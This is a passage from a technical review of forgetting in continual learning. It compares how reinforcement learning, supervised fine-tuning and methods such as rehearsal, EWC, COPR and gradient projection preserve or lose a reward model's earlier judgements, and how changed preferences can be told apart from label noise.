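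Pretraining alone doesn't prevent forgetting in supervised learning either. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes two large robot models that learned tasks in sequence by imitating demonstrations. Without old examples, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 56 to 76 points. The resistance in the title appeared when training mixed in stored demonstrations, and the pretrained models needed fewer of these than small models trained from scratch. With 2% of the old data, the pretrained models' success fell by about 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for the small models.

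A few steps of further training quickly restored much of the lost performance, as in Hetherington and Seidenberg's arithmetic network.

### Forgetting on newer tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because many used datasets much older than the models, whose pretraining data might have included similar material. They assembled five visual reasoning tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. Before training on these tasks, the model generally assigned lower probability to their correct answers than to those in an earlier benchmark.

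They trained Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on the tasks in sequence. They recorded accuracy on each task just after the model had trained on it and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Model size | GRPO | GSPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55.9% → 44.3% | 64.7% → 49.9% | 57.5% → 35.3% |
| 4 billion | 59.3% → 48.5% | 70.1% → 55.9% | 62.8% → 40.3% |
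| 8 billion | 66.1% → 56.6% | 69.4% → 55.6% | 62.6% → 42.6% |

These averages slightly understate forgetting because they include the last task, which no later training could disturb. Over the first four tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model lost an average of about 14 points with GRPO, 18 with GSPO and 28 with supervised fine-tuning. The model also lost some of its abilities from pretraining. Its average score on a set of outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO, 50.9% with GSPO and 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

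In Luo and colleagues' experiments, models of every size forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, so the results don't contradict *RL's Razor* as flatly as the paper's title suggests. They do undermine the stronger claim that reinforcement learning makes forgetting negligible. The novelty of the tasks may explain the forgetting, though the five tasks also differ greatly from one another, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on only one new task.

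The two groups also disagree about what to measure. Shenfeld and colleagues predict forgetting from the KL divergence on the new task, which a developer can measure without any old data. Luo and colleagues argue that this works only if the old and new tasks are similar enough, and that the divergence on old tasks is what matters. They prove that

loss of average reward on an old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

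where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With B = 1, H = 200 and D = 0.0001, the loss can't exceed 0.1. With D = 0.01 the limit is 1, which rules out nothing, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes.

Their experiments give some support to this criticism. When GRPO included a KL penalty on the current task, final accuracy rose from 48.5% to 52.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model but fell from 44.3% to 42.3% in the smallest. Both models learned the new tasks less well with the penalty.

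### Forgetting in widely used models

Experiments designed to study forgetting may not resemble how models are ordinarily developed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) instead compared existing models before and after further training, using 12 public benchmarks to test almost 30 combinations of model and training.

They counted questions that a model had answered correctly before the training and got wrong afterwards, since learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. In multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are just lucky guesses that later fail. If a question has k options and accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, they estimate the share of such changes as

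(1 − a) / (k − 1) · (1 − b)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions is 70% both before and after training, but 12% of the answers change from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Average accuracy doesn't show these changes. The formula subtracts 3 points for guessing from the 12% that changed from right to wrong, which leaves 9% forgetting.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Models trained on a narrow set of programming problems forgot a lot, while those trained on a broader mixture forgot less. For reasoning training, Harmon and colleagues grouped supervised and reinforcement learning together because the two behaved similarly. This seems to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which found a sharp difference between them. But Harmon and colleagues' models also varied in training data and starting point, which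 could easily have hidden a difference between the methods.

Larger models usually forgot less, but the evidence is mixed. Harmon and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which forgetting grew with model size, and Luo and colleagues found that size made little difference between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how models presented their answers. Certain programming models, for example, put their answers inside Python code or gave a number when the test required a letter, so the test marked them wrong. Forgetting would also look milder in released models than in experiments, because developers are unlikely to release a model that has obviously lost many of its abilities.

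### What carries over to reward models

Most of this evidence concerns models that write answers or move robots. Shenfeld and colleagues credit training on a model's own outputs with protecting old skills, but a standard reward model learns from fixed pairs of answers that it didn't write. Even if developers collect new pairs from the latest policy, the reward model still isn't learning from its own outputs.

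Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on science questions to test whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses the model's own answers or because it also learns from incorrect ones. One method, SimPO, trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers with a logistic loss much like a reward model's. It forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The evidence is indirect because SimPO still trains a policy, but it suggests that a reward model should behave more like the supervised cases. A language model that writes out its verdicts might forget less, because developers can train it by reinforcement learning on verdicts it has written itself.

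Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen reward models, each on one preference dataset labelled by a smaller reward model, and then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality. A Qwen model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons was 1.48 points more accurate than its smaller teacher on new pairs from that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset. Keeping the model's internal representations close to the pretrained ones improved transfer in many cases, which fits the idea that narrow training damages generally useful features. But each model was trained on only one dataset, so the experiment measures transfer to other datasets rather than forgetting during later training.

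Le and colleagues based their main measures on accuracy, and Bhandari and colleagues reported accuracy and margins but no calibration error. In Bhandari and colleagues' results, when honesty training followed instruction-following training on UltraFeedback, accuracy on instruction-following rose slightly to 87.8%, while the average margin nearly doubled to 15.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 15 means a confidence above 99.999%, but about one judgement in eight was wrong. The implicit reward may therefore have become more overconfident about the preference it learned first, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. The average margin can't settle this, because a minority of pairs with enormous margins could have produced it, and calculating the calibration error would require the margin of every pair.

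## Which methods update a reward model without retraining it from scratch?

Several methods can preserve a reward model's earlier learning while a developer trains it on new comparisons. They replay old examples, hold important weights in place, keep old outputs from changing, remove the part of each update that would damage earlier learning, or put new learning in separate parts of the system. Researchers who have applied such methods to human preferences have mostly protected the policy rather than the reward model.

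*φ-DPO* (Truong, Tran and colleagues, 2026) calls it "not feasible" to relearn a reward model at every step of continual learning, and uses a form of DPO instead. That seems too pessimistic, since *HPSv3++* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model for images whose main update took about two hours on eight GPUs. Protecting only the policy is also risky, because if the reward model forgets how to judge an old skill, further training against it can weaken that skill in the policy.

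### Bringing back old examples

Rehearsal mixes a sample of old examples into the new training data, which protects whichever model trains on the mixture against forgetting. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons a week and keeps 5% of the old ones for rehearsal. In week 52, the developer would train on 3,550 comparisons instead of the 52,000 needed for full retraining.

Replaying a sample of old comparisons requires some stored data and some extra training, and it covers rare cases poorly. If 51 of the 51,000 old comparisons involve insults, a random 5% sample contains two or three of them on average and has a 7% chance of containing none. Developers can sample rare cases more heavily, as Lipton and colleagues did with their danger buffer, but they have to know which cases matter.

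Sometimes the old ground truth is no longer available. For example, a self-driving car might lose the sensor that measured whether it was in the middle of the lane, while its passengers still want it to stay there. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CORe3, a method for this problem that rehearses old rewards rather than old experiences.

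Their simulated agents learned five tasks in sequence, each with two objectives. A one-legged robot, for example, drew its objectives from saving energy, moving forward, moving backward, jumping high and staying low. The environment rewarded only the current task's objectives, but the researchers tested the agent on every objective so far, with varying weights on each. CORe3's reward model has a shared network that processes the situation and action, and a separate output, called a head, for each objective. It works in four steps:

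1. While the environment rewards an objective, that objective's head learns to predict the reward.
2. When the task changes, the agent clears its stored experience and adds heads for any new objectives.
3. For each new experience, the environment supplies the current rewards and the old heads predict the missing ones.
4. The policy trains on the real and predicted rewards together.

Suppose a step forward earns the robot 0.8 from the environment, and the old energy head predicts −0.3. If each objective has a weight of one half, the total reward for the step is 0.25. Without the old head, energy use would have no effect on training, and the robot could learn to waste energy.

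CORe3 protects the policy by using reward predictions from old heads. To protect those heads, it updates only the heads for current objectives after the first task, so an old head's predictions stay the same as long as the shared network beneath it is also fixed. Li and colleagues prove that if no predicted reward is wrong by more than δ, relying on the predictions lowers the agent's total reward by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 2, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But δ is the largest error in any situation, including situations the agent never met while the true reward was available. Nothing corrects an old head's errors in those situations, which is the usual weakness of a frozen evaluator.

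The main results use hypervolume, which measures how good the agent's range of trade-offs between objectives is. Plain fine-tuning scores 1 on this measure in every environment.

| Environment | Rehearsing old experiences | Penalising weight changes | CORe3 | True rewards for every objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Grid world | 4.21 | 2.26 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
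| Four-legged robot | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| One-legged robot | 2.03 | 1.01 | 8.23 | 7.84 |

Rehearsing old experiences did worse than CORe3, probably because those experiences contain no examples of trading an old objective against a new one. Li and colleagues report that CORe3 beat the best alternative by 171%, which is the difference between average improvements of 293% and 122%. About 155 of those 171 percentage points come from the one-legged robot. The rewards were also simple functions of a robot's movements, and much easier to predict than people's preferences. CORe3 also needs a new head for every objective, and the researchers trained five copies of the reward model to make its predictions more reliable.

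### Holding important weights in place

A method that stores no old examples can instead discourage changes to the weights that old judgements depend on. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

loss = new loss + (λ/2) · Σ F(i) · [w(i) − w_old(i)]²

Here w(i) is a weight, w_old(i) is its value after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F(i) estimates the weight's importance as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's output, so it is large for weights that strongly affect old predictions. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for more important weights.

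EWC works well when an old judgement depends on only some of the weights. If the old comparisons had involved only detail, the penalty would restrict changes to the detail weight but not the length weight. EWC works less well in the earlier example with two preference pairs, where the weights for detail and length start at (1, 1), the old pair's feature difference is (1, 1) and the new pair's is (1, −2). For a Bradley–Terry model, a pair's contribution to F(i) is P(1 − P) times the squared difference in feature i. The old pair has P = 88%, so F is about 0.105 for both weights.

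Because the EWC penalty constrains both weights equally, it doesn't change the direction of learning. The old margin still falls by one fifth as much as the new one rises, as in unprotected training, and the penalty only makes training stop sooner. With λ = 9.5, the new margin settles at about 0.7 and the old one at about 1.7. The weights (3, −1) would leave the old margin intact, but EWC misses them because it penalizes changes to each weight separately and can't represent how a rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other.

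A related method, memory aware synapses (MAS), measures each weight's importance by how sensitive the network's output is to changes in it. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used MAS to protect a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model from forgetting, and provides a rare direct measurement of forgetting in an evaluator. The model first learned from comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts about relationships, then from comparisons for 28 other topics, such as books, travel and cooking.

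| Reward model | Accuracy on relationships | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| After relationships only | 74.4% | – |
| After both, without MAS | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| After both, with MAS | 72.0% | 74.8% |

MAS prevented about half of the forgetting and barely reduced new learning. Each test set had more than 38,000 pairs, so sampling error can't explain the difference, though another training run might give a somewhat different result. The new data were also fairly similar to the old, since both involved summaries of Reddit posts.

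These penalties require storing each weight's old value and its importance, which adds 16 billion numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. They also make learning harder as more weights become important to some earlier task.

### Keeping old behaviour

Different sets of weights can produce the same answers, so another approach is to preserve a model's outputs while letting its weights change. Han Zhang led work on two such methods for language models, continual proximal policy optimisation (CPPO) and continual optimal policy regularisation (COPR), both of which protect the policy.

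CPPO modifies PPO for a policy that learns from one set of preferences after another. The policy writes summaries, and the reward model scores them. CPPO then checks whether each summary's probability and score are unusually high or low relative to the average and standard deviation. CPPO uses the result to set two weights, α for learning from the summary and β for keeping its probability close to what it was under the old policy.

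| Probability under the policy | Reward-model score | Learning weight α | Retention weight β |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Either one is near average | | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A probable summary with a low score is a bad habit, so retaining it would get in the way of unlearning it. An improbable summary with a high score is a good idea the policy should use more often. The final step trains the policy to maximise

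α · (PPO objective) − β · [log π_new(answer) − log π_old(answer)]² − critic's loss

The middle term requires storing one probability for each word or part of a word in the answer, whereas a full KL divergence would require one for each of the roughly 50,000 entries in the model's vocabulary.

After training on both sets of Reddit topics, the better of two versions of CPPO scored 3.21 on a larger reward model trained on all the comparisons. Ordinary PPO scored 2.61, and PPO retrained on both sets scored 2.67. But CPPO already scored higher than PPO after the first set, 3.18 to 2.63, before the second set could cause any forgetting. Much of its advantage therefore came from general improvements to PPO.

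CPPO also relies on the current reward model to identify which old behaviour to keep. Zhang and colleagues assume that this model scores old prompts much as the previous one did, but even with MAS its accuracy on them fell by 2.4 points. If the reward model forgets, CPPO may preserve the wrong behaviour.

COPR removes the need for a separate reward model. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, describe four steps:

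1. Turn people's ranking of the answers to a prompt into evenly spaced rewards. With two answers, the preferred one gets +0.5 and the other −0.5.
2. Calculate a target by multiplying each answer's probability under the previous policy by exp(reward/β), then rescaling so that the listed answers add up to 100%. Here β controls how far the target moves.
3. Train the policy to match the target.
4. When later preferences arrive, keep matching the old targets on a small stored sample of old prompts.

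Suppose the previous policy splits its probability 30:70 between answers A and B, and people prefer A. With β = 1, the target probability for A is 0.3 × e^0.5 divided by (0.3 × e^0.5 + 0.7 × e^−0.5), or 54%. Once the policy gives A 54%, training stops raising that probability. DPO has no such stopping point and can keep widening the gap between two answers each time it replays them. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports this widening, and also that DPO's answers became less varied than COPR's.

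A fixed target limits overconfidence but doesn't produce calibration. With two answers, COPR always shifts the log-odds by 1/β, whether 60% or 99% of people prefer A. The first version of COPR can also add a scoring head to rank unlabelled answers, but the fourth step constrains the policy's probabilities, not the head's scores.

Later versions adjust the strength of the old constraints automatically, raising it when the policy drifts further from an old target than it was when the new task began. *COPR* (2024) reports a test on three tasks in sequence (answering questions, summarising posts and continuing film reviews). Storing 10% of the old examples instead of 1% increased the average score from 0.764 to 0.784 and cut forgetting from 0.041 to 0.019. Forgetting also varied with the order of the tasks, from 0.027 to 0.049 over four orders with 5% of the old examples stored.

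The 2025 version compared the methods on the same three tasks. COPR averaged 0.778, close to the 0.786 average for retraining on everything. DPO with 5% of the old data scored 0.758, and CPPO scored 0.742. The researchers blamed CPPO's reward model, saying that using MAS to protect it was a significant bottleneck when the tasks differ this much. Zhang led the work on both COPR and CPPO, so the comparison isn't independent. CPPO was also designed to work without stored examples. Still, the results suggest that the success of MAS on two sets of Reddit posts doesn't extend to more varied judgements.

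Truong and colleagues also protect behaviour without a reward model. They pair an answer that retains old knowledge with one that shows forgetting, and use DPO to train the model to favour the first.

A developer could apply the same idea directly to a reward model by storing some old pairs with the margins the model gave them and penalising any change in those margins. In the two-pair example, only the weights (3, −1), which EWC missed, keep the old margin at 2 while raising the new one to 5. This method would preserve the model's rankings and its confidence in them, including where they are wrong.

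### Removing the harmful part of an update

Gradient projection changes each update before it reaches the weights. *HPSv3++* applies it to HPSv3, a reward model trained mainly on images from older generators. The new data came from Qwen-Image, a more capable generator. For each prompt, annotators picked the best and worst of six images, once for how well the image followed the prompt and once for how good it looked.

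At each training step, the method calculates one gradient on a batch of new pairs and another on a batch of old pairs. If their inner product is positive, the update should help the old pairs too, and it goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the method replaces the new gradient with

g′ = g(new) − [g(new) · g(old) / |g(old)|²] · g(old)

This removes the component that points against the old gradient. An earlier method called A-GEM used nearly the same rule.

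In the two-pair example, the new direction is (1, −2) and the old one is (1, 1). Their inner product is −1, and the squared length of the old direction is 2, so

(1, −2) − (−1/2) · (1, 1) = (1.5, −1.5)

Moving in this direction does not change the old margin, because (1.5 × 1) + (−1.5 × 1) = 0. Training moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1), where the new margin is 5 and the old margin is still 2. The new margin rises only 10% more slowly per step than it would without projection. If the two directions were exactly opposite, projection would remove the whole update and the model would learn nothing from the new pair.

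In practice, training uses the average gradient of a batch, so projection protects old pairs only on average. Suppose a batch contains two old pairs with differences of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their average gradient points along (1, 0). An update of (0, 2) passes the test, although it raises the first margin by 2 and lowers the second by 2. Projection also allows updates that raise old margins, so it does not stop the model from becoming overconfident about old judgements.

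#### What happened to accuracy

The two-stage update first used projection, then added a module that adjusts the scores to the image generator's capability and its progress in reinforcement learning.

| Version | Older comparisons | New pairs, appearance | New pairs, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on a newer base model, before the update | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
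| After projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After both stages | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Projection raised accuracy on new pairs by 7.5 and 12.4 points, while accuracy on older comparisons fell by 1.1 points. A successful update should produce this pattern, but the study did not compare projection with plain fine-tuning, so its results cannot show how much forgetting projection prevented. Projection barely improved on the original HPSv3 for appearance, because moving to the newer base model had lowered accuracy there by 7 points.

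The new labels may also have been unusually easy to reconcile with the old ones. The developers discarded a human judgement if both the original HPSv3 and another AI judge disagreed with it. This removed some annotation errors, but it may also have removed cases where people really did disagree with the old evaluator.

The second stage's 10-point gain on older comparisons is surprising, because its only human labels were about the appearance of the new images. That stage also trained the model to rank images from different generators. Many older comparisons may be between images from a strong generator and a weak one, so recognising the better generator would help. On two other older benchmarks, the final model was less accurate than the original HPSv3, by 0.8 points on ImageReward and 1.7 on PickScore. Some forgetting may have caused these losses, but the change of base model could also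 explain them.

#### Why a wider spread isn't better calibration

*HPSv3++* also reports the spread of scores among images for the same prompt. After projection, the standard deviation doubled from 2.79 to 5.63 for images from Qwen-Image, but rose only from 3.53 to 3.65 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator. The paper interprets a wider spread as a sign of familiarity, since the model separates images more clearly when it has trained on similar ones.

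That is plausible, and Razin and colleagues showed that a wider spread can help a policy learn. But the spread doesn't show whether the reward model's confidence is right. If two images' scores differ by 2.79, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one 94% of the time, and if they differ by 5.63, 99.6% of the time. After projection, the reward model was right on only 75% to 80% of the new test pairs. If its margins on those pairs were typically this large, it was badly overconfident.

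A wider spread of reward scores may not help the policy. GRPO usually divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so doubling every score leaves the advantages unchanged.

The second stage directly trains the model to widen its scores, so greater spread afterwards isn't independent evidence of familiarity. In one test, the developers kept the images the same and changed only the model's input for how far reinforcement learning had progressed. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average spread rose from 0.72 to 1.05. If a score margin of 1 grew by the same ratio, it would become about 1.46, and the predicted preference would rise from 73% to 81%. People's preference between two fixed images doesn't depend on training progress, so at most one of these predictions can be calibrated.

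The updated model was still better for training image generators in some respects. When people compared images from two Qwen-Image generators on 100 prompts, they preferred the one trained with HPSv3++ over the one trained with HPSv3 77.5% of the time. But both reward models led to overoptimisation. Over 500 training steps, the SDXL generator's score on a separate composition test fell from 0.869 to 0.831 with HPSv3++ and to 0.803 with HPSv3.

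Projection required the developers to keep all 285,000 old training pairs and calculate a second gradient at every step. *HPSv3++* calls the added computation negligible, but the second gradient could nearly double the computation per step if the old and new batches were the same size. A developer who has kept all the old data could instead interleave it with the new data, and would need to compare the two methods to know whether projection is worth the trouble.

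### What can projection do if gradients barely conflict?

Bhandari and colleagues found that gradients for old and new preferences were almost perpendicular on average, even when a model forgot a lot. At a cosine of −0.007, projecting out the conflict between them would remove a component only 0.7% as long as the gradient. Whether projection helps depends on why the measured conflict is so small.

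Projection on small batches is nearly useless if noise hides a real conflict. In the earlier example of two opposed preferences with a measured cosine of −0.01, projection adds 1% of the old gradient to the new one. Only a tenth of that addition lies along the direction of the conflict and the rest is noise, so projection cancels 1% of the conflict.

Larger batches of old examples would average out more of the noise. In this example, the old batch would have to be about 100 times larger for signal and noise to be equally strong in its gradient, and projection would then remove about half of the conflict. A developer could approximate this with less computation by averaging the gradients on old examples over many steps, though these gradients become outdated as the weights change.

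Curvature causes a separate problem for projection. If the gradient on the old pairs starts close to zero, projection has very little signal to use at first. The method recalculates this gradient at every step, but it can respond only once old judgements begin to get worse. Rehearsal or a penalty on changed margins may work better in such cases, since both pull old judgements back.

### Adding new parts

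A developer can avoid overwriting the old network by freezing it and training something new beside it. Examples include CORe3's heads and a separate LoRA adapter for each kind of judgement, such as medical answers or programming. An old adapter can't forget anything while it is frozen. But Truong and colleagues warn that LoRA alone doesn't guarantee against forgetting, because adapters are prone to it when several tasks share them, and adding new ones can shift the model's internal representations.

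The second stage of HPSv3++ also added a module for generator capability. It froze the image and language networks and trained the new module, the scoring head, and the layers connecting the two networks. The module's last layer started at zero, so at first the model gave exactly the same scores as before. This prevents a sudden disruption, but the scores can still change as training continues. When the developers trained the module in advance and then froze it, accuracy on the older comparisons was 77.8%. Accuracy rose to 81.8% when they let the module keep learning, and to 86.7% when they started it from random weights.

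Adding adapters makes the system grow. If each adapter has 1% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model, a new one every week adds about 4.2 billion parameters in a year. The system also needs a way to choose the right adapter, and a question about medical software might fit two of them. The adapters' scores may not be comparable, since training on preference pairs doesn't fix the zero point. A score of 3 from the medical adapter could mean a worse answer than a score of 2 from the programming adapter.

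### Editing text instead of weights

If the evaluator is a language model that judges answers against written criteria, a developer can update it by editing the criteria, without changing the model's weights. Baldo and colleagues' penalty rules serve a similar purpose alongside a frozen reward model. People can read and test these criteria and rules, and restore any they removed by mistake.

Changing a judge's written rules can still damage its judgements. A rule against flowery language might improve the scoring of medical answers but make the judge score poetry too low. Rewriting a long list of criteria could also drop a rule that still matters. Calibration can also suffer, because a half-point penalty like Baldo and colleagues' turns a 0.3-point lead into a 0.2-point deficit, reversing the preference even if people don't mind the fault that much. Checking every answer against the rules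 also takes extra computation.

A judge could instead look up similar cases that people have decided and read them before giving its verdict. This resembles using the hippocampus without training the cortex. New cases take effect at once, and deleting a case removes its influence completely, which helps if a user withdraws permission to use their data. But the judge has to store and search the cases, read more text for every verdict, and handle contradictory decisions.

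Truong and colleagues object that retrieval adds to a model's input without changing its internal knowledge, so such systems struggle with new tasks and shifts in the data. This limitation matters when no stored case resembles the new one. But keeping a judge's internal knowledge unchanged is also one reason to use retrieval. It may work better for exceptions and recent changes than for skills the judge has never learned.

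### Losing the ability to learn

Protecting old judgements always restricts learning to some extent. In the two-weight example, projecting every update away from one old pair leaves the weights only one direction in which to move, and protecting a second, independent pair leaves none. Large networks have far more directions, but a method that keeps every old constraint will gradually use them up. HPSv3++ removes only one direction at each step, which leaves more room to learn but protects old judgements less.

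Networks can also lose the ability to learn when no method is protecting what they learned earlier. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence. In one experiment, where each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, roughly what a simple linear network could achieve. This differs from forgetting because the network was always tested on the task it had just practised.

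As training went on, more of the network's units became inactive, its weights grew, and its internal representations became less varied. The researchers countered this with continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small number of little-used units to new random values. This kept the networks able to learn. An evaluator updated this way might lose old knowledge, however, because a unit that is rarely used may still be needed to recognise a rare danger.

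In later work, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss, and that fixing one was not always enough. Combining layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, with weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, worked well in many of their tests. Weight decay can conflict with EWC, which holds important weights at their old values even if these are large.

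It is unclear how soon a reward model would develop this problem, because Dohare and colleagues' networks were much smaller and went through far more task changes than a reward model does in a few rounds of updates. A reward model updated every week for years would be a closer match. Training a new reward model from the same base model in each round, as Bai and colleagues did, prevents the effects of updates from accumulating.

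### What each method preserves and costs

| Method | What it preserves | What it protects | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Judgements on a sample of old examples | Whichever model trains on the sample | Stored data and extra training; rare cases may be missing |
| CORe3 | Predictions of old rewards | Reward model and policy | A head for each objective and several copies of the reward model |
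| EWC and MAS | Weights that old outputs depend on | Whichever model has the penalty; in CPPO, MAS protected the reward model | Two stored numbers per weight; less room to learn |
| CPPO's retention term | Old answers that score well | Policy only | Dependence on a reward model that may itself forget |
| COPR | Relative probabilities of old answers | Policy only | Stored examples, 1–10% of old data in its tests |
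| Gradient projection, as in HPSv3++ | Average performance on batches of old data | Reward model | Stored data and a second gradient at every step; slower learning when gradients conflict |
| Separate heads or adapters | Old parts, as long as they are frozen | Reward model or policy | Growing size, choosing the right part, and scores that may not be comparable |
| Edited criteria | The judge's weights, but not necessarily its verdicts | Language-model judge | Checking rules for every answer; rules can conflict or disappear |
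| Retrieved cases | The judge's weights and a record of past decisions | Language-model judge | Storage, searching and longer inputs; little help with unfamiliar cases |
| Continual backpropagation | The ability to learn | New learning rather than old judgements | Possible loss of rarely used knowledge |

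## When should an evaluator forget?

Protecting a reward model's earlier judgements makes sense only if they are still right. If people's preferences have changed, a method that preserves an outdated judgement preserves a mistake. A brain has the same problem when its circuits for lasting values still assign a high value to a tree that has stopped fruiting. Updating an evaluator therefore requires identifying which judgements are out of date, and a new label that contradicts an old one isn't enough to show that the old one is outdated.

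### Four causes of a surprising label

Suppose a reward model has learned that people asking how to treat a minor burn prefer a short answer to a long one, and predicts this choice with 80% confidence. Then someone prefers the long answer in a new comparison. This preference has at least four possible causes, and each calls for a different update.

| Cause | What might have happened | Best update |
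|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed | People used to want quick instructions and now want explanations | Adopt the new preference and give old comparisons about length less weight |
| The context differs | The new label came from a nurse preparing a lesson | Learn that nurses prefer long answers, and keep the old judgement for everyone else |
| The label is noise | The person clicked on the wrong answer | Change almost nothing |
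| The old judgement was always wrong | The short answers left out a warning against using ice, and earlier labellers didn't know it mattered | Correct the judgement and remove or relabel the old comparisons |

In all four cases, the training data may contain only a prompt, two answers and a label. The Bradley–Terry loss then raises the long answer's score relative to the short one's with the same strength, 0.8, which is far too strong if the label came from a misplaced click.

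An evaluator needs the same new judgement whether preferences have changed or the old judgement was wrong, but the cause affects how to treat the rest of the data. If preferences changed, the old comparisons were accurate when people made them. If the labellers missed a danger, their other medical comparisons need checking too. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually give feedback during or just after an interaction, so their judgements can mislead when an answer's consequences appear later.

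More labels help rule out noise. Suppose there is initially a 5% chance that people have switched to preferring the long answer 80% of the time. One label for the long answer raises this to 17%, two in a row to 46%, and four in a row to 93%. But the same run of labels could come from four nurses, or from four people who had just learned about the ice. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need to know who was asking, or ask the earlier labellers about the same answers again.

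Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same questions more than once. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, making 60 choices per session. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated scenario about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs.

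Some participants based their choices on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They might have become tired, in which case an AI system should probably ignore the change, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later choices. Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone could not show which explanation was right. A developer has to know this to decide between giving recent choices more weight, which suits a real change of mind, and using training methods that tolerate wrong labels, which suit noise. The sessions spanned only about two weeks, so the study provides little evidence about slower changes.

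Response times might supply some of the missing information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that infers people's current preferences from examples in its input, without retraining. The paper argues that binary choices don't contain enough information for this, but proves that, under its assumptions, adding response times makes the preferences identifiable. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer over a scenario tended to answer it slightly less consistently, so response times seem to carry some information about how firm a choice is.

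### Forgetting everything at the same rate

A developer who expects preferences to change, but doesn't know which ones, can give all recent labels more influence. With a sliding window, the evaluator trains on only the newest labels. Discounting keeps the older ones but gives a label k rounds old a weight of ρ^k, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

When an evaluator is fully retrained on all past labels, ten rounds favouring one kind of answer take ten opposite rounds to cancel, but with discounting at ρ = 0.8, three are enough. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies discounting to DPO. Ordinary DPO gives old and recent labels equal weight, so it treats a change in preference as label noise. In tests on comparisons with simulated preference changes, the discounted version did better than ordinary methods when the change was strong and recent, and matched them when there was little or no change.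 Including the date in the prompt did not meaningfully help ordinary DPO.

Discounting old data limits precision even when preferences stay the same. With ρ = 0.8, an estimate can never be more precise than one from nine equally weighted rounds, however many rounds the developer collects. Discounting also weakens judgements that recent data don't cover. If comparisons involving insults appeared only in the first round, their weight falls to about 1% of its original value after 20 more rounds, even though people still dislike insults. Uniform forgetting therefore makes an evaluator relearn preferences that never changed, and it may have no new examples to learn from.

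Sometimes only the scale of the feedback changes. A person who scores an AI agent's behaviour in real time may gradually become stricter without changing their mind about which actions are better. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles this by comparing scores only within five-second windows. Each window contains ten scores, and differences smaller than 5% of the scoring range count as ties. If the person becomes stricter by the same amount for everything, the shift cancels within each pair, so the old comparisons stay valid and the reward model can keep learning from them.

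Keeping preferences in a model's input avoids overwriting its weights, but the model may still use an outdated preference. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested how well 25 language models tracked users' preferences over time. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they picked the superseded preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The effect is small, and ten of the models scored below chance overall, so many of their errors must have had other causes.

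### Restoring uncertainty where predictions fail

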